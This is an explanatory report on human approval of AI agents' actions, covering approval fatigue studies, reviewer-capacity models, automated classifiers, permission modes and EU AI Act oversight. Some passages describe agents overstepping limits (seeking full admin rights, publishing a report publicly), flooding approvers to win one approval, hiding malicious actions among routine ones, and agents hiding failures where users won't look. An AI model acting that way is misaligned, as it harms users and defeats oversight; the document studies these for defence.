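People seem to do better when they understand what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these and let 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required go ahead.

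That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but the conditions were easier. Participants needed only about 11 minutes, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Their answers also depended on what was at stake. Only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was traveling, while 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Some may have allowed the call because they wanted it made, rather than through inattention.

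Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a request should show. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send it. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the request alone gives no reason to refuse. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats:

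| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

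Each format had only 20 participants, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Overall, though, fuller requests led to fewer unsafe approvals but took about twice as long to answer, and participants found them more demanding. At 100 requests a day, answering the short descriptions would take about 27 minutes and answering the fullest format about 55. A developer who wants people to read fuller requests therefore has to send fewer of them.

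### Reports of agents damaging files

Many people who get frequent requests turn them off. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports, mostly from GitHub, of agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Confirmed harm was described in 158 of them, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the request contained too little information about what the action would do, and at least six involved both problems. One uninformative request showed a long script for replacing a single word in a file and included an option to allow that kind of command without further requests.

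Zhong and colleagues say that users turn on automatic approval because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports fit that explanation, but they don't show that users would have stopped the damage if they had been asked. They also can't show how common such damage is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. An AI agent labeled all the reports, and the researchers then reviewed its labels by hand.

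Faults in the model contributed to 168 reports, and faults in the surrounding software contributed to 218, so better confirmation requests would solve only part of the problem.

### How agents can push people out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents also erodes the skills needed to supervise them. It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when something goes wrong. A developer who leaves all the coding to an agent, for example, may gradually lose the knowledge needed to judge its commands.

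Training could make this worse, because developers often use people's reactions to train their models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for writing confident, simplified requests, which are even easier to approve without thinking. An agent that could predict what its user won't inspect could also hide its failures there.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which heavy use of AI was associated with weaker critical thinking and too much reliance on its answers, but they present the training loop only as a possibility. A trusted display would weaken that loop because the agent wouldn't write the request, so training couldn't improve how the agent words it.

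Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well.

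### Flooding the approver

An attacker can also tire people out on purpose. A hijacked agent can keep sending bad requests, and it needs only one approval.

Suppose a person wrongly approves each bad request with probability *p*, whatever happened with the others. The chance of at least one approval in *n* requests is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If *p* is 20%, three requests give the attacker a 49% chance of success, and twenty give a 99% chance.

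Kodathala and colleagues tested flooding on a simulated approver that sometimes misses a detail. Flooding always succeeded when the gateway set no limits on requests. With limits, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against every design that tied approvals to exact terms, including ASU. Tying approvals to exact terms can't prevent this because the approver has agreed to the attacker's action.

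ASU's default limits are:

- It merges identical requests.
- Only one request can wait for an answer in each session, and only three for each user.
- An agent can make six calls per minute.
- Three refusals lock the agent out.

A hijacked agent could keep its repeated requests from being merged by changing the amount by a penny each time. An attacker could also trigger the lockout to delay the owner's real payments, although a delayed payment usually does less harm than a stolen one.

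These limits are easy to add, but developers can't assume that an agent runtime includes them. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure flooding in seven of the approval mechanisms they audited, and none of the seven limited it. In five runtimes, a single model response created 20 requests at once.

No trial seems to have tested merging duplicate requests or limiting their rate with people approving an agent's actions. The 45% to 60% figure depends on how often the researchers assumed the approver would miss a detail. A real person might become suspicious after several strange requests, or might approve one to make them stop.

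### Asking less often

The simplest remedy for fatigue is to send fewer requests. In the dialog experiment by Busse and colleagues, people who had seen twenty routine dialogs were about half as likely to act on the changed one as people who had seen a single dialog.

In Yan's study of agents, participants who answered fewer requests did not block more of the actions that went too far. A model approved eight of the required actions for 44 participants, leaving them ten requests, including all seven for actions that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% among people who answered all 18 requests. Another 35 participants first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They answered 10.9 requests on average, but their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who answered all 18. They had mostly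 chosen "ask me" as the rule and then said yes when asked. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to build up, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer requests over a working day.

Removing requests also creates gaps. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions in which each request made the approver more likely to accept the next one:

| When the gateway asked | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
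|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| About everything | 35% |
| Only about amounts and new payees | 31% |

In the last row, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that the gateway allowed without asking for confirmation. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation can't show which policy is best. But it illustrates how unchecked actions can cancel out most of the gain from better attention.

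Another way to reduce requests is to let the agent make provisional changes and have the user review them together at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this. It still asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less input from the user, and the agents succeeded as often as before. These results don't show how carefully people would read the final list of changes. The method also doesn't suit bank transfers, which usually can't be undone.

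### Making people slow down

Software can make people wait before they approve, or make them do something that requires reading. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same dialog over and over, then put an important instruction in a part of it that had never mattered before:

| Design of the dialog | People who followed the instruction the first time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% |
| Key text in yellow on black | 15% |
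| Animated highlight and a delay | 59% |
| Moving the mouse across the key text | 58% |
| Retyping the key text | 73% |

In a more realistic experiment, people who thought they were evaluating online games saw a dialog asking them to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". With the ordinary dialog, 61% installed it, compared with 32% of those who had to retype the name and 31% of those who saw the highlight and delay. Installations from the genuine Microsoft hardly changed, at 63% with the ordinary dialog and 60% with the other two, so the designs weren't just discouraging people from installing software in general.

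Reading the false name didn't always stop people from installing the software. Of the 31 people who had to retype the name and still installed the software, 23 could later pick it out from a list. In pilot tests, people who noticed the error and went ahead often said that their antivirus software made them feel safe. This is another reason to have the owner copy a payment's account number from the invoice rather than the approval page.

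In a smaller experiment, extending the delay from five seconds to ten did not help, because it reduced approvals of harmless requests as much as approvals of suspicious ones.

Retyping took the most time, and Busse and colleagues report that people in a 2014 follow-up didn't get faster at it with practice, though they did get faster at moving the mouse across the text. In Busse and colleagues' own replication, the median time for the mouse design fell from 32 seconds on the first dialog to under 5 seconds by the twentieth. In their main experiment, the mouse design also eliminated almost all of the extra mistakes that people made after twenty routine dialogs.

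No trial seems to have tested any of these designs on an AI agent's approval requests. The nearest evidence comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 303 people dealing with compromised agents that tried to deceive them. Warnings worked when they interrupted the person's work and were easy to verify. But interrupting people for every routine command would give them more reason to turn the requests off, so it makes sense to save these designs for rare, high-stakes actions.

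### Planted requests and breaks

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person notices them. Someone who misses one could take a break, retrain or hand over to a colleague. Anthropic's study used a planted request to measure attention, but no trial seems to have tested whether planted requests improve it. In Busse and colleagues' experiment, people who had lost more money on their first mistake made slightly fewer mistakes afterwards. The correlation was weak, and people may learn even less from a planted request that costs them no money.

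Planted requests also add to the number of requests. If people learn that most alarming requests are tests, they may stop taking real ones seriously. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results in performance reviews.

They also recommend enforced breaks and rotating the work among several people. The brain-imaging research gives some support for breaks, since attention recovers after time away from the warnings, but nobody seems to have tested either measure on people who approve agents' actions. In the same research, changing a warning's appearance helped people keep noticing it. On a payment page, that could make a fake harder to recognize, because the owner would be used to the page looking different each time.

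## Choosing which actions need a person

A user can read only a limited number of confirmation requests carefully, so the agent's developer has to decide which actions should require one. The decision usually depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, whether it affects other people who never agreed to the risk, and how unclear it is what the user wants.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible harm | Outsiders affected? | Doubt about the user's wishes | Ask first? |
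|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project folder | There is nothing to undo unless the contents leak | Usually none | No | Little | No |
| Delete a branch (a separate line of work in a code project) | Yes, if another copy exists | Up to weeks of lost work | Perhaps colleagues | Some, if the work looks unfinished | Only if the branch holds the sole copy |
| Email a client | No | A leak or a damaged relationship | Yes | Wording, recipients and attachments | Yes |
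| Pay £5,000 to Example Ltd | Rarely | £5,000 | Yes | Whether the invoice is right and still due | Yes |

The answers depend on the details as well as the type of action. Reading the payroll file is riskier if the agent can also send email, because nobody can undo a leak. Deleting a branch loses nothing if the team has already merged it into the main copy. A rule based only on the tool's name will get both cases wrong.

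### When a request is worth the interruption

A rough calculation shows how the considerations combine. Asking is worthwhile if:

***p* × *L* × *c* > *k***

Here *p* is the chance that the action is bad, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *c* is the chance that the person would catch it, and *k* is the cost of asking. Suppose 1% of the agent's £5,000 payments are wrong and the owner would catch 60% of those. Asking about each payment then saves £30 on average, which easily justifies a minute of the owner's time. If one file read in a thousand causes £50 of damage, asking about each read would save an average of 3 pence per request at the same catch rate.

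The four considerations cover *p* and *L* but leave out *c*. A user who can't understand a long shell command will rarely catch a bad one, so asking for confirmation achieves little, however dangerous the command is. It would be better to block the command, run it in a sandbox or send it to someone who can understand it.

The cost *k* is also more than a minute of time, because each request can make the person less careful with later ones.

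### A model of reviewer capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this burden for a coding agent. Software called a guard gives each of the agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the others. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a reviewer.

Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard, such as disguised attacks and harmless commands that look alarming. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

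These labels are open to dispute. Three other reviewers labeled the same actions, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 corresponds to 71% observed agreement. Researchers usually call a kappa of 0.52 moderate.

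The three reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant person. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Turan had told them to take different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was inevitable, and the figure doesn't measure how much real people would disagree. It does illustrate why one company may reasonably want more requests than another.

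The model then assumes that the reviewer catches every bad action at first and gets worse after a certain number of reviews, *C*. The chance of catching a bad action at review number ℓ is:

***r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))**

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, catches 80% of bad actions by the 35th, and falls to a floor of 20% by the 65th. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the guard should send:

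| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that run at the best share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation, not a trial with people, and Turan says they follow directly from the assumption about fatigue. When Turan left fatigue out and weighted a missed action of the worst kind 50 times as heavily as a needless request, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person.

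The best shares are also probably much too high for everyday use, because about two thirds of the test actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, while most of what an agent normally does is routine.

### More reviews, fewer catches

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and 10 of them are bad. The guard is fairly good at ranking them by risk, and the bad ones arrive evenly spread among those it sends for review. With Turan's formula and a capacity of 25, the reviewer would do as follows:

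| Actions sent for review | Bad actions among them | Average chance of catching each | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 30 | 8 | 99% | 7.9 |
| 50 | 9 | 87% | 7.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

If the guard sends all 100 actions, the reviewer sees every bad one but catches about two fewer than if the guard had sent only the riskiest 30. The other 70 contain just two bad actions, and reviewing all 70 leaves less attention for the eight bad ones among the riskiest 30.

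This works only if the guard can distinguish risky actions from safe ones. If it chose 30 at random, they would contain about three bad actions, and the reviewer would do better to look at all 100. A reviewer who could start with the riskiest actions would lose nothing by continuing down the list, but an agent usually needs an answer before its next step, so the reviewer usually can't sort the actions by risk first.

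Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh. Multiplying every chance in the third column by the same fraction would reduce the catches without changing which row is best.

An attacker could exploit the same limit by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that sent 26% resisted the attack until about 100 routine actions, but by 250 it did no better than the first guard. The simulation assumes that the guard always sends the malicious action for review, but a guard with a higher threshold is more likely to let that action run without review.

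Turan limits the argument to judgments that remain subjective. Where the truth eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, developers can measure how often the person and the software are right and use whichever is right more often. The £5,000 payment involves both kinds of judgment. Software can check whether account 12345678 belongs to Example Ltd, but not whether the owner still wants to pay.

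### Only the user knows what they want

Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable, partly because only users know what they want and partly because automated reviewers can be misled. Anthropic argues that an automated reviewer already does better than the typical user. Both claims could be true, so it helps to examine their premises separately.

An automated reviewer compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions, which are often vague. "Fix this bug" leaves unclear whether the agent may change the database. "Read the file and follow its instructions" seems to authorize whatever an attacker has put in the file. A more capable model can't supply information that nobody has given it. Wang and colleagues cite a study of coding tasks in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74%.

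This premise is sound, but it doesn't show that people should approve individual actions. A user can often supply the missing fact before the agent starts, which avoids an interruption later. Wang and colleagues propose this approach.

Many bad actions can also be recognized without private knowledge. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Claude Code's auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another, an agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing records but tried to get a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

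Wang and colleagues also cite a program that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often those users approved. On Claude Code's permission prompts, a program that always predicted "approve" would be right 97% of the time.

### Automated reviewers can be misled

Text that deceives an agent may also deceive the model that checks it. Wang and colleagues say better models won't remove this circular dependency. They also cite evidence that models trained specifically as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training data.

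In Anthropic's own tests, its classifier missed 12% of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The 7% doesn't apply to ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

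A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the classifier, because the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with auto mode off. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted them to the current models and the classifier might do better.

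The results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are more informative about automated review. With the GPT-5.6 Sol model, 19.03% of attacks succeeded in full-access mode, compared with 5.83% in the mode where an automated reviewer checks actions. The reviewer may not account for the whole difference, since the modes could differ in other ways. OpenAI has also updated the reviewer since then. Still, the comparison suggests that one model can protect another even though both are vulnerable to attack.

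Attackers can mislead people too. To show that people are necessary, Wang and colleagues would need evidence that people catch attacks an automated reviewer misses, and do so often enough to justify the interruptions.

### A person's answer is more reliable than a guess

Wang and colleagues prefer that users state what they want directly rather than have a model infer it. For example, a user can write a rule that lets the agent read only files in the project folder. Ordinary software can enforce this rule without judgment. A model that must decide whether reading a system file is "relevant to fixing the web app bug" has to guess at the user's setup and tolerance for risk.

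The argument is convincing for written rules but weaker for approvals. Clicking "allow" expresses what a user wants only if the user has read the request. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a task such as reorganizing a program's login code can produce dozens of requests and turn users into "OK-button machines". They reply that designers should improve the requests instead of removing the person. They point to browser security warnings, which people heeded more often after designers made them simpler and less frequent.

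That hope is reasonable, but Anthropic compared the classifier with how people answer requests today. The 1,053 testers in its study did far worse than the classifier.

Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice, noting that as of April 2026, none of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions. This argument is already out of date. Claude Code's auto mode makes such a check, and Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

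### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model then rated the severity of any harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, both from 0 to 10. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

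Serious harm (rated 7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, which could explain the whole gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and six in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, the rates would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automatic, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

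The users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, recommends manual approval for "sensitive work, unfamiliar code". If users already followed that pattern in May, manual sessions would have carried more risk of serious damage. Conversely, auto mode suits long tasks, so its sessions may have contained more actions, which would make its lower rate more impressive.

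The grader is another weakness. A model judged the harm, and it may have overlooked the same kinds of harm as the classifier.

The production figures therefore add only a little to the controlled study, though they support the same conclusion. Together they are good evidence for automated review of routine coding commands. They don't show that a classifier should approve a £5,000 payment to a new account, where the owner may know something about the supplier that isn't in any file. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes production changes.

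The two sides differ less in practice than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues want software to approve low-risk actions automatically and ask a person about high-risk ones. They cite RTBAS, a research system of this kind that stopped every targeted attack in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

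### When coding agents ask

Claude Code lets the user choose how often it asks. Its documentation lists six modes:

| Mode | What runs without a request |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folders and a few other harmless actions |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands such as moving and copying |
| Plan | Reading files, plus commands the classifier approves where auto mode is available |
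| Auto | Everything, subject to background safety checks |
| Don't ask | Reading files in the working folders and tools the user approved in advance; Claude Code refuses almost everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

In recent versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless a setting overrides this. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and team subscribers.

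A few actions lead to a request or a refusal in every mode. They include tools that the user has marked "ask", tools that need an answer from the user, and commands that would delete critical folders, although a user who bypasses permissions can turn off the check on deletions. In auto mode, the classifier should also never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to do one of these.

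When Codex operates a computer's screen, it requests permission before using each app, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*. The user can choose "Always allow" to stop further requests for that app. Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions. Files and shell commands have separate settings.

### How often browser agents ask when they should

A browser agent clicks buttons on ordinary websites, where "Next" might open a page or place an order. The software around the model can't easily distinguish the two, so developers train the model to recognize consequential steps and ask the user to confirm them.

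OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes this approach for Operator, a browser agent from 2025. OpenAI considered how badly a mistake could hurt the user or others and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator was supposed to ask the user before steps such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting a calendar entry. On some high-risk sites, including email sites, the user also had to watch Operator work.

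In OpenAI's tests, the agent's original model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. Its successor did so in 94%, including every financial transaction. For the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, *OpenAI system card*, a summary by the browser company Tabbit, gives 98% for financial confirmations, 99% for high-risk ones and 93% for general ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the next major model, is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions or lose data.

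Although 98% is a high rate for a model, it is low for a payment control, because an agent that made 50 payments a year would make about one without asking. The rate also doesn't measure needless requests, since a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

These figures describe how a model usually behaves, which an attacker may be able to change. A hijacked agent can skip asking for approval. A bank or gateway that refuses every unapproved payment doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so for payments the model's own request for approval should be an extra precaution.

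### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

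- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

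Depending on the risks, a company could therefore comply by using automated review with human monitoring. For some actions, though, approval beforehand may be the only effective oversight. A stop button doesn't help if the agent completes a bank transfer in under a second and nobody can reverse it.

The Act may also do too little about approval fatigue. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn a customer about over-reliance, but the customer may still give one employee 500 approval requests a day.

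An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk. The main high-risk categories are uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.
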